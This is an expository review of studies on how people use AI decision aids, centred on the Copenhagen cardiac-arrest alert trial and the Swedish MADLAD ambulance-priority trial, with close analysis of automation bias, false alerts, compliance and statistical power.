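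*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three prompt designs on 199 people recruited online, who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. In one design, people made a decision before seeing the advice. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in the third they saw it only on request. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice appeared at once with an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

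All three designs can slow an operator down. Take the earlier example of a 20-second task with a prompt that needs six seconds to handle:

- If the operator must decide first, every case takes the full 20 seconds plus the time to read the advice and reconsider. No level of accuracy can make this faster than working without advice, so only fewer errors can justify it.
- A forced delay of ten seconds raises the cost of the prompt to 16 seconds, unless the operator can use the wait for other work. The prompt then saves time only if more than 80% of suggestions are usable.
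- Advice on request costs nothing until the operator asks for it, and could save time if operators ask mainly when they are stuck. But a dispatcher who does not suspect a cardiac arrest has no reason to ask, so this design is of little use for catching missed events.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested how the timing of advice matters when people are in a hurry. Participants solved logic puzzles with different forms of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how people used each form and which forms were useful. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the assistance differently from others. A design that works best without time pressure may therefore be the wrong choice for a dispatch desk, or suit only some of the dispatchers.

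Some evidence supports having experts decide before they see the advice. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite studies in which people who first formed their own view used the advice more appropriately and decided more accurately. It is unclear whether this benefit holds under a ten-second limit. In 2026, Rosbach and colleagues still listed testing such designs under time pressure as future work.

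### Do experts make the same mistakes?

Much of the recent evidence for automation bias comes from people paid to do short online tasks. They earn more by finishing quickly, they often know nothing about the subject, and nobody suffers if they are wrong. Accepting every suggestion may therefore be sensible for them. If so, we would learn little from the results about a controller who is responsible for real aircraft.

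The pattern that Ziadeh and Knoche found fits this objection. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks. (The subgroups add up to ten rather than nine, so the counts are approximate.)

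Motivation is one plausible reason for the pattern. Another is whether people could check the advice. Most of the studies that found the bias asked for predictions, and nobody can check a prediction about reoffending by rereading the file. Experts who examine an image or a text can often see whether the advice is right. The survey compares different people doing different tasks, so it cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being able to check the advice. Small studies of experts can also miss a modest effect.

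The pilots are the clearest counterexample, because they were professionals in a realistic cockpit with five other indicators to consult, and nearly all of them still acted on the false alarm. Clinical studies show a similar but weaker effect. In earlier medical research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, wrong advice overturned correct judgments in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. Low motivation may have played some part even among the pathologists, who were unpaid and knew that no patient depended on their answers.

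Experience seems to reduce reliance on the AI. Experts in the pathology experiment reported their years of work in one of four bands, and each higher band was associated with 0.06 less movement towards the AI, or 0.18 between the least and the most experienced. But this figure combines good and bad advice. Experts who move less towards every suggestion also lose some of the benefit of the correct ones, so experience lowers a as well as b.

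The expert studies support a narrower claim than the online studies, which is that professionals sometimes give up a correct judgment, or skip a check they know they should make, because software proposed something else. How often they do this varies too much between tasks to apply any single rate to a control room. A reasonable guess is that it happens less when the evidence is already in front of them, as it was for the pathologists, than when they have to look for it elsewhere during an apparent emergency.

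Short experiments also don't show how experts behave after months with the same software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found only 51 that dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. The pathologists saw the AI's advice on just 20 images after a short training session. An operator may see that many suggestions in a morning, and could learn where the software tends to fail or just get used to clicking accept.

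## Cardiac arrest alerts at the Copenhagen emergency call centre

Blomberg and colleagues tested AI alerts with dispatchers at the emergency call centre in Copenhagen, who were dealing with real patients, unlike the pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment. The software flagged more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers recognised, and flagged them sooner. Yet dispatchers did not recognise significantly more arrests when the alerts appeared on their screens.

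The centre serves 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Most of its dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics. A person in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so the dispatcher has to work out what has happened from someone else's description. In *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies and found that the most common obstacle to recognising cardiac arrest was agonal breathing, a gasping that can continue after the heart stops and that callers often mistake for normal breathing.

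Once dispatchers recognise an arrest, they send an ambulance and a doctor and talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR). The chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with each minute without resuscitation, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, a study of the Copenhagen software by Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021). Their team included two of the trial's investigators.

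### A new estimate every second

The software transcribed the call and estimated the probability of cardiac arrest from the transcript. It updated the estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. The probability rose if the caller said the patient was unconscious, and rose again if the caller then mentioned blue lips. A seven-minute call produced about 400 estimates, and a single estimate above a fixed threshold triggered an alert.

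An earlier version of the software also used background noise. Gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest, but passing buses and dragged chairs sounded similar and caused many false alerts, so the developers restricted the software to words. They had trained it on Danish calls from 2014. The trial's investigators told Zicari and colleagues that it missed more arrests when the caller spoke another language or a heavy dialect, or was not with the patient.

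The alert was a conspicuous message on the dispatcher's main screen that did not block other work or require a response. Dispatchers helped design it in several workshops. Before the trial, the lead investigator presented the software at four one-hour staff meetings, and the software showed every alert for a month so that most dispatchers would see one.

Accounts differ on what a dispatcher was supposed to do after an alert. Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers who heeded an alert had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a less strict protocol, in which dispatchers asked again whether the patient was conscious and breathing and could then dismiss the alert. Heeding a false alert under the first protocol sends two vehicles to somebody who may not need them, while a false alert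 under the second may take only a few seconds of questions to dismiss.

### From 169,049 calls to 654

Between September 2018 and December 2019 the centre received 226,130 calls. The software processed only 169,049 of them, because its servers were too small for the load and kept failing. It flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242. In 2,581 of these the alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. In the other 2,661 the software recorded when it would have raised the alert but did not show it. Because the researchers randomised calls rather than dispatchers, the same dispatcher could see an alert on one flagged call and not on the next.

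The researchers then removed 4,588 calls from the analysis. Of these, 4,283 were false alerts, for which the Danish cardiac arrest registry had no matching case. The remaining exclusions covered calls such as repeat reports of the same incident and arrests in which somebody had started CPR before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests:

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
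| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the software flagged it | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time until CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For recognition, Blomberg and colleagues report a p-value of 0.15, and the 95% interval for the alert's effect, calculated from the counts, is from 1.6 percentage points worse to 6.8 percentage points better.

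The timing result is less ambiguous. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared or, when it was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. If dispatchers had been acting on the alerts, the first delay should have been much shorter than the second.

Some of the paper's figures disagree. The recognition rate with alerts is 93.1% (296 of 318) in the text but 93.7% in the table, which would fit 296 of 316. One sentence swaps the groups, assigning the 304 recognised arrests to the alert group. The average recognition time with alerts is 1.72 minutes in the text and 1.71 in the table. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.23 for 296 of 318 and about 0.13 for 296 of 316, so the published 0.15 matches neither exactly but is closer to the table's version. The difference is not significant under any version of the figures.

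The table also shows that dispatchers in the alert group recognised 90 more arrests than they gave CPR instructions for. Some callers may not have needed instructions (28% worked in health care), and some could not reach the patient. But a perfect alert would have added only 22 recognised arrests to this group, so whatever prevented instructions in those 90 calls may have mattered more than missed recognition.

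The researchers removed the false alerts, so the main comparison cannot show whether such alerts led dispatchers to make commission errors, such as telling a caller to give chest compressions to someone whose heart was beating. The trial also did not measure survival. The investigators told Zicari and colleagues that measuring it would have required several centres or about eight years.

### Little room for improvement

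Blomberg and colleagues planned for 356 calls in each group, enough to detect a 10-point improvement with 95% probability. They based the 10 points on an earlier study of recorded calls, in which the software's recognition rate was that much higher than the dispatchers'. That study counted all arrests, but the trial analysed only those the software had flagged. In the group without visible alerts, dispatchers missed 32 of 336 arrests (9.5%), so the improvement could not have reached 10 points even if every alert had succeeded.

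A more plausible aim would have been to halve the number of missed arrests, an improvement of 4.8 percentage points. With 654 calls, the trial had about a two-in-three chance of detecting an improvement of that size, so its result does not rule out a moderate benefit. Dispatchers in the alert group missed 22 arrests, and would have missed about 30 at the control group's rate. The alerts may have helped them recognise the other eight, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

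Dispatchers recognised a much larger share of the analysed arrests than of arrests overall. Across all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the processed calls, their sensitivity was 77.5%, compared with 85.0% for the software. They missed about 250 arrests, but only 54 of these were among the 654 analysed. The rest were in calls that the software also failed to flag or that the researchers excluded.

One reason may be that the software uses the dispatcher's words as well as the caller's. A dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest asks whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and the answers then raise the software's estimate above the alert threshold. The alert would tend to appear when the dispatcher already suspected an arrest, and would be absent when nobody had asked the right question. Zicari and colleagues report that the software and the dispatchers missed the same patients, although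 the software missed fewer. If so, the dispatchers' mistakes and the software's are not independent, which makes the alerts less useful.

Blomberg and colleagues also raise the possibility that dispatchers learned from the alerts they saw and then did better on calls without them, which would narrow the gap between the groups. This effect was probably small, because dispatchers recognised about 75% of arrests before the trial and only 77.5% during it.

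### Why dispatchers may have passed over true alerts

Dispatchers missed 22 arrests with a correct alert on the screen and took 20 seconds to recognise the others. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) point out that the trial measured outcomes and did not investigate the reasons for them. They suggest that either false alerts led dispatchers to distrust the software or recognition was already too high to improve. The second explanation cannot explain the missed arrests or the 20 seconds. Two of the researchers work for Corti, the Danish company that developed the software they planned to study.

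False alerts are the most obvious possible explanation. The software's positive predictive value was 17.8%, almost the same as in the base-rate example's invented call centre, while the dispatchers' was 55.8%. Dispatchers therefore had some reason to trust their own judgement when they disagreed with the software about a call.

Approval fatigue is a less convincing explanation, because dispatchers saw far too few alerts to be worn down by repetition. If the centre's roughly 65 dispatchers shared the 2,581 visible alerts equally, each saw about 40 in 16 months, or two or three a month, and about seven of the 40 were correct. That may still be enough to teach dispatchers to distrust the alerts, and each would already have seen about five, four of them false, during the month of practice before the trial.

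Dispatchers also had little chance to correct a bad first impression of the software, because the centre had no structured way for ambulance crews to report back to dispatchers what they had found. A dispatcher who dismissed a true alert might never learn that it was true, and would remember it as a false alarm. The 22 missed arrests could therefore have lowered dispatchers' opinion of the software, even though its alerts had been correct.

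The design of the display may have contributed, because a dispatcher who is typing and listening to a frightened caller can overlook a silent message that requires no answer. Zicari and colleagues suggest adding a sound, and wonder whether dispatchers were the right people to design an alert that was supposed to interrupt them. Requiring an answer would at least have produced better evidence. The software recorded when each alert appeared, but the published results don't count the alerts that dispatchers saw, checked and rejected, so readers can't tell whether dispatchers overlooked an alert or disbelieved it.

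Amann and colleagues put more weight on trust. The alert gave neither a reason nor a level of confidence, so a dispatcher who disagreed with it could only obey it or ignore it. They propose highlighting the words that triggered it. A dispatcher who saw "blue lips" and "won't wake up" on the screen could check the alert quickly, and could easily dismiss a false one caused by a word the software had misrecognized. But they also cite experiments in which explanations did not make people follow the software more often and sometimes made its errors harder to notice. Dispatchers would have to spend time reading the explanation during the call, too.

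The trial's data don't fully support their paper's statement that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts. Dispatchers recognised 93% of the arrests in the alert group, and the results don't show which of those recognitions the alert prompted. Some of the 20-second delay may have come from dispatchers following the gentler protocol. They had to notice the message, ask two questions and wait for a panicked caller to look at the patient and answer, which could easily take 15 seconds and use up most of the time that the software gained.

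All of these explanations are guesses. Limited room for improvement has the strongest support because it follows from the trial's counts. Distrust after so many false alerts seems the most likely reason for the missed arrests, but interviews with the dispatchers involved would have been better evidence than argument.

### What it would have cost to follow every alert

If dispatchers had followed all 2,581 visible alerts, they would have treated 2,122 calls (about 82% of the alerts) as cardiac arrests when no arrest had occurred. But they would also have recognised the 22 arrests they missed, and Blomberg and colleagues calculate that they would have recognised the others 20 seconds sooner. If a patient's chance of survival falls by 10% a minute, it falls by about 3% in 20 seconds. The calculation assumes that dispatchers accept each alert as soon as it appears, without asking the caller anything.

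Obeying the false alerts would have increased emergency ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. The software raised 4,283 false alerts across both groups, but in 2,764 of those calls the centre sent the full cardiac arrest response anyway, presumably because many of the patients were seriously ill in some other way. Obeying the alert would have changed the response only in the other 1,519 calls.

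Full compliance in both groups would also have caught all 54 missed arrests, with 28 extra emergency responses for each. If recognising an arrest during the call saves one in 20 of these patients, the 1,519 extra responses would have saved two or three lives. The one in 20 is an assumption, but the true figure is unlikely to be far higher, because overall survival is generally below 10%. Whether the extra responses would have been worthwhile depends on what the ambulances would otherwise have been doing. The 2.7% increase excludes the vehicles with doctors on board, which the protocol also required. A city has fewer of those, so their workload would probably have risen by more.

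The risk to people wrongly identified as being in cardiac arrest is modest. Prolonged chest compressions can break ribs, but a conscious patient will usually object before that happens.

Asking before dispatching would avoid most of this burden. If the two questions take 10 seconds (again an assumption), checking all 2,581 alerts would take dispatchers about seven hours over the 16 months. Catching even a few of the 22 missed arrests would justify that time, so it would be better to train dispatchers to check alerts than to obey every one. The check helps only if the caller's second answer is more accurate than the first, and a caller who mistook gasping for breathing may well do so again.

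### Later studies of cardiac arrest and stroke calls

The Copenhagen service put the software into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the disappointing trial was published. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), summarises two later evaluations. A 2023 analysis of the Copenhagen software's errors found a positive predictive value of 17.1%, so false alerts had apparently not become rarer. Many of the arrests the software missed involved misleading descriptions, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. A Swedish study found that software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. Both studies were retrospective, and the reviewers rated them at high risk of bias.

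Comparing software with call handlers on recorded calls can make the software look more useful than it is. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) wrote with Corti, reported that Corti's software detected 5.5 percentage points more arrests in recorded calls than call handlers did in a French pilot and 3.9 points more in an Italian one. The Copenhagen software outperformed dispatchers by a similar margin, but patients got almost no benefit from it.

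Work published in 2025 mainly reinterpreted the trial. The review *Cardiac Arrest* repeated the investigators' call for fewer false alerts. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* used the software as an example of a system that gives advice without explaining its reasons.

The largest new effort in these two years is a stroke detection model that Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues built for the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway (*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, 2026). It combines a transcript of the call with the patient's hospital history and prescriptions, which the centre could retrieve through the national identity number. On 2,980 recorded calls, the model had a sensitivity of 80.6% (81.0% in the abstract), specificity of 79.6% and positive predictive value of 54.1%.

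The positive predictive value would be much lower in live use. Strokes made up 23% of the sample because the researchers had deliberately collected stroke calls, but local stroke numbers suggest that only about 1% of the roughly 56,000 emergency calls Bergen handles each year concern a stroke. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the value would fall to just under 4%, and operators would face about 31 false alerts a day. Iversen and colleagues warn that their sample inflates the figure, and they had not yet tuned the alert threshold. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more strokes. An earlier Danish model that used only the words of the call had a sensitivity of 63.0% and a positive predictive value of 24.9% in more than 340,000 incidents. Those results are probably closer to what an operator could expect.

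The Norwegian model found nine of 14 strokes that operators had missed, but it recognised only nine of 41 false alarms as such. These are too few cases to show much about its value to an operator. The researchers made no overall comparison with operators because their earlier work had shown that the operators' measured sensitivity for stroke depended on what was counted. It was 63.4% when they counted only the official code chosen for the call, and 76.8% when they also counted other signs that the operator suspected a stroke. That 13-point difference is larger than the software's lead over dispatchers in Copenhagen, so claims that software beats dispatchers may depend on how the dispatchers' performance is measured.

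No published randomised trial appears to have tested a redesigned alert. Lee and colleagues searched six databases up to August 2026 and included 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch. Only two were randomised: the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish trial of software that ranks patients waiting for an ambulance. They excluded preprints and conference papers, so they could have missed a recent trial. Sujan and colleagues planned to test Corti's software in Wales, but only in simulations.

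A new trial would have to be larger than the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving in missed arrests, researchers would need about 910 confirmed arrests that the software had flagged. Collecting that many in Copenhagen would take almost two years at the first trial's pace.

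## Ambulance priority suggestions at two Swedish dispatch centres

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports MADLAD, a randomised trial in central Sweden in which software suggested which of several waiting patients should get the next ambulance. With the suggestions, dispatchers changed many of their decisions and took about half as long to make them, whereas the Copenhagen alerts made little difference to what dispatchers did. The decisions also seem to have become slightly better, but the evidence for that is weaker.

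### One free ambulance and several patients

The two centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland, serve about half a million people with 32 ambulances at peak hours. At each centre, two or three nurses answer the calls and one dispatcher sends out the ambulances. The nurses ask questions from a rule-based program that helps them set a priority. Priority 1 patients get an ambulance with lights and sirens. Priority 2 patients need urgent care but have no life-threatening symptoms, according to *Ambulance Care*, a guide from Akademiska sjukhuset, the university hospital in Uppsala. They are usually the ones who wait, because the centres tend to keep an ambulance in reserve for the next priority 1 call. The median time to dispatch in the trial was 45 minutes.

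Priority codes don't help much in choosing among these patients. An earlier study, *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019), found that at every priority level, hospitals admitted about half of the Uppsala patients whom ambulances took to an emergency department. An early version of the risk model predicted admission, critical care and death better than the nurses' priorities did.

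The trial covered situations in which an ambulance became free while at least two priority 2 patients were waiting. The dispatcher ticked a box beside each patient and pressed a button marked "predict". The software randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In one, it marked the patient with the highest estimated risk, and the dispatcher could click on the mark for more information. In the other, it calculated the same risks but hid them. In both groups, the dispatcher was supposed to confer with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

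The software proposed a patient and left the rest to the dispatcher, which is level 4 on the automation scale. It gave this advice on request, which suits the task because a dispatcher with one ambulance and three patients knows there is a decision to make. According to *EMDAI*, a record from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the tool, the developers reworked it after studying how the centres operated.

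Dispatchers were supposed to exclude from the trial any situation in which something other than medical risk would decide which patient got the ambulance first, such as one patient being much closer to it or lying outdoors in the cold. The trial therefore tested advice on only one part of the dispatcher's job, comparing patients' medical risk.

### The vital-signs score used as a yardstick

The researchers used the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS2, to decide whether the ambulance had gone to the right patient. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff measure breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and give each up to three points depending on how far it is from normal. They add two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 1 to 4 is low, 5 or 6 means the patient needs an urgent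 response, and 7 or more means the patient needs emergency assessment.

The researchers counted a decision as correct if the patient who got the first ambulance had the highest NEWS2 in the group or tied for it. They normally took the score from the ambulance crew's first measurements. The crews did not know whether the dispatcher had seen a suggestion, so this could not have biased their measurements.

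Trial patients averaged about 3 points, well inside the low band, so many of the decisions must have been between similar patients. The measure does not account for the size of the difference. Sending the ambulance to a patient with 2 points instead of one with 3 counts as the same error as sending it to a patient with 1 point instead of one with 9.

NEWS2 can also give low scores to patients who need urgent treatment. In *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025) studied 3,990 adults at an English emergency department, 164 of whom needed time-critical treatment. Nearly half of the 164 scored 4 or less, including 18 of the 21 who needed emergency surgery and 9 of the 11 who needed antibiotics for an open fracture. If a Swedish dispatcher sent the ambulance to someone with an open fracture before someone with a fever, the decision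 could easily have been right but counted as an error.

This may have favoured the software. Compared with dispatchers, it more often put patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever first, and those conditions directly affect the signs that NEWS2 measures. The researchers had not trained it on NEWS2. It estimated the chance of four other outcomes:

- the ambulance crew finds a problem with the patient's airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness
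- the ambulance drives to hospital with lights and sirens
- the crew gives treatment or warns the hospital in advance
- the hospital admits the patient within 72 hours, or the patient dies within 30 days.

But the researchers combined these estimates in the ratio 4:2:1:1 to make the result behave like NEWS. The software was therefore designed fairly directly to match NEWS, the measure used in the comparison, while the dispatchers were trying to judge who needed an ambulance most.

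### A small gain over a low baseline

Dispatchers pressed the button in 1,845 situations between February 2021 and December 2024. After exclusions, 1,245 situations with 2,764 patients remained:

| | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 660 | 585 |
| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS2 | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| First ambulance went to the software's top patient | 80.9% | 54.0% |
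| Median time from pressing the button to dispatch | 96 s | 202 s |
| Median total time to dispatch for the patient sent an ambulance first | 29 min | 32 min |

The difference of 5.8 percentage points in the share of correct decisions corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.28 (p = 0.047). The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct decision in the two groups, so 1 would mean no effect. Its 95% interval runs from 1.00 to 1.63, or from no benefit to a gain of about 11 percentage points.

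Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7% of situations, even though each involved at least two patients, because ties counted as correct. Unaided dispatchers beat chance by only 6.8 points and dispatchers with suggestions beat it by 12.6, so the suggestions almost doubled a very small advantage. Dispatchers in Copenhagen had recognised 90% of the arrests in the trial's analysis without visible alerts, so the Swedish dispatchers had much more room to improve. That room may be smaller than it appears, though, since some of their "errors" were probably good decisions that did not count as correct under NEWS2.

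The ambulance went to the patient with the highest score in one extra situation for every 17 in which the software showed a suggestion, or about 38 extra situations over the whole trial. On average, the patient sent an ambulance first scored 1.08 points higher than the others when dispatchers saw the suggestion and 0.62 points higher when they did not. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

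Spangler and colleagues also compared patients on the outcomes the software predicted, using 1,106 situations from the first centre. The ambulance went to the patient with the worst combined outcome in 69.6% of situations with suggestions and 63.0% without. This gives some reassurance that the main result isn't specific to NEWS2, but it isn't independent confirmation, because it uses the same decisions and judges them by the outcomes the researchers had trained the software to predict.

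### Following and overriding the suggestion

Dispatchers who saw the software's choice picked the same patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who could not see it. The difference of 27 percentage points is a better measure of the software's influence than the 80.9% compliance rate, which overstates it. If everyone who would have agreed anyway still did so, dispatchers followed the software's choice in about 58% of the cases where they would have picked someone else.

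At least 78% of the situations involved exactly two patients, so a random choice would have matched the software's a little under half the time. Dispatchers agreed with the software only slightly more often than that, at 54.0%. In Copenhagen, by contrast, the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients. Software that judges differently from dispatchers helps only if they can tell when to believe it.

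The Swedish dispatchers were not especially good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Spangler and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed every suggestion, 72.2% of their decisions would have been correct instead of 68.3%. Dispatchers overrode about 126 suggestions, and following those would have produced about 26 more correct decisions. If, for simplicity, every situation is assumed to have involved two patients with different scores, then each override turned a right choice into a wrong one or the reverse. On that assumption, dispatchers overrode 76 of the right suggestions (16%) and 50 of the wrong ones (27%).

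On the same assumption, the dispatchers followed 73% of the wrong suggestions, slightly more than the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed in the flight simulator. The students could have checked a reliable gauge, but the dispatchers had no equivalent because nobody could measure the patients' vital signs until an ambulance arrived. Following a wrong suggestion was therefore often a reasonable bet rather than a failure to check.

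Some of the overrides that look harmful may also have been sensible. The software used the nurses' recorded answers, the words in their notes, and details such as the patient's age and the time of the call, but not the call audio. Holmström, Blomberg and colleagues (2026) studied 123 difficult calls at three Swedish centres where nurses take all the calls. Their paper, *Stay Calm and Pick Up Signs to Understand the Cause*, describes nurses listening for panting or asking a caller to hold the phone to a patient's mouth. A nurse who had heard something worrying could tell the dispatcher, but the software could use that information only if the nurse had recorded it. The trial's published results don't give the reasons for overrides or how often dispatchers consulted a nurse.

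These dispatchers followed advice, while those in Copenhagen apparently did not. Spangler and colleagues attribute the Copenhagen result to low compliance and call for research on how to build trust, but the kind of decision may matter more than trust. Following a Copenhagen alert, which was usually false, meant sending two vehicles. In Sweden, the ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients anyway, so following a suggestion required no extra resources. The Swedish dispatcher had also asked for the suggestion and was not in the middle of a call when it appeared. Uppsala University Hospital also wanted staff to use the suggestions. Its trial registration, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, describes staff as "encouraged but not required to comply".

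Compliance may have fallen during the trial. Spangler and colleagues found no significant change over time and describe the intervention as stable, but they estimate that the odds of following a suggestion fell by about 2% a month (p = 0.07). Over 46 months, that decline would take compliance from about 87% to about 73%. The data are compatible with no decline, but they are poor evidence of stability. Approval fatigue seems an unlikely cause, because the software showed only about 21 suggestions a month across all the dispatchers. The dispatchers might instead have become more confident about rejecting suggestions.

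Dispatchers also showed no sign of learning from the suggestions. Their accuracy in the control group stayed flat throughout, whereas the technical support agents seemed to keep some of their gains during software outages. A support agent could read a suggested answer and remember it, but dispatchers can learn much less from a mark beside a patient's name, especially if they never find out how ill the patient was.

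### Red for confident, orange for less confident

The mark was red when the software's confidence in its choice was above a threshold and orange when it was below. The researchers used pilot data to set the threshold so that roughly half of the situations would fall on each side.

Red suggestions were correct more often than orange ones (78.5% versus 67.4%, a statistically significant difference), but dispatchers followed both about equally often (81.7% versus 80.3%). By a rough calculation, the trial can rule out a gap of more than about seven percentage points in favour of red in how often dispatchers followed the suggestions.

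Even the orange suggestions were correct more often than unaided dispatchers were on average (67.4% against 62.5%), so a dispatcher aiming for accuracy might reasonably have ignored the colour and followed suggestions of both colours. The comparison is imperfect because the situations that produced orange suggestions may also have been harder for dispatchers.

Spangler and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had followed every red suggestion but made the same decisions on the orange ones, accuracy would have been 71.8%, almost the same as with full compliance. So about 3.5 of the 3.9 points that dispatchers lost by overriding the software came from overriding red suggestions.

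One possible reason is that red and orange are ambiguous. On a dispatch screen, red could easily seem to mean that the patient is in greater danger, when it means that the software is surer of its ranking. Even a dispatcher who understood the code would not know from the colour alone that red suggestions were right about eight times in ten and orange ones about seven. A short label with those figures would be worth testing, though dispatchers would need time to read it.

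### Half the time to a decision

The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 106 seconds shorter when dispatchers saw a suggestion. Without one, dispatchers had to compare several patients, usually in conversation with colleagues, which took much longer than typing a word or a short reply. A suggestion that takes a few seconds to read can shorten that comparison considerably, even if the dispatcher doesn't always follow it.

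The researchers had not planned this analysis but added it after clinical and administrative staff pointed out that dispatch time mattered. Unplanned analyses deserve some suspicion because researchers can try many and report the striking ones, but this gap is too large to dismiss easily. The 95% intervals for the two medians, 82 to 135 seconds and 176 to 265 seconds, are far apart.

The figure probably overstates the time a centre would save by installing the tool. Timing started when the dispatcher pressed the button, so it left out the time spent ticking boxes and checking whether the situation qualified. Dispatchers in both groups had to do this, but dispatchers at a centre without the tool would not. If these steps took 20 seconds, for example, the saving would shrink to 86 seconds.

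The saving was also small for patients, since someone who has already waited half an hour gains little from saving a minute and three quarters. The service may benefit more, because a free ambulance gets moving sooner and the dispatcher can move on to other work. The published results don't show whether dispatchers saved time by having shorter conversations with the nurses, skipping them, or hesitating less. Accuracy was no worse with the faster decisions, so on average any harm from less checking did not outweigh the benefit of the advice.

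### How fragile is the result?

The finding on accuracy is at the edge of statistical significance, with a p-value of about 0.05, which is modest evidence whichever side of the threshold it falls on. After the researchers had added hospital measurements to those from the ambulances, each vital sign was still missing for about 4% to 5% of patients. They used statistical software to fill the gaps ten times with plausible values, partly drawn at random, and combined the results. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random seed, the number that starts the draw, can change whether the result is significant.

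The trial was also too small. The researchers planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because they needed to include the study in a doctoral thesis. This is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Even 1,500 was probably too few. They expected accuracy to rise from 65.3% to 70.3%, and the usual formula requires about 1,370 situations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. With 1,500 in total, the chance was only about 55%. A significant result from a small trial is more likely to overestimate the effect than to underestimate it.

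Another problem is that dispatchers knew at once which group they were in, and some may have tried again when no suggestion appeared. The researchers had expected this, so the software kept the same patients in the same group if a dispatcher selected them again. But adding another patient triggered a new draw, which might produce a suggestion. The researchers excluded situations where the draws gave different groups.

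The numbers fit this explanation. The software should have split the situations about equally, but before exclusions there were 969 with suggestions and 876 without. The researchers removed 350 draws because no ambulance left before the next comparison, and 200 of these were in the control group. If dispatchers tried again mainly when they found a choice difficult, the exclusions removed hard cases from the control group and made unaided dispatchers look better than they were, so the trial would underestimate the benefit of suggestions. The bias could also run the other way, and the similar age and sex of patients in the two groups is not enough to rule out either bias. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, worse than the Copenhagen trial, and advised caution about its modest gain.

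The repeated draws suggest that some dispatchers wanted the advice, though not necessarily all the time. During the trial, the centres handled 51,782 patients who met the basic criteria, and 12,650 of them waited more than 30 minutes, which usually means that ambulances were short. Dispatchers entered 4,207 patients into comparisons. They may have skipped the tool when they were busiest, so the results provide little evidence of how it would work under the greatest time pressure.

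Researchers who built the tool also ran the trial. One of them, Hans Blomberg, is deputy director of operations at the Uppsala ambulance service, according to Akademiska sjukhuset. The researchers took some precautions against favouring the tool, such as writing the main analysis before extracting the outcome data, and they published the code.

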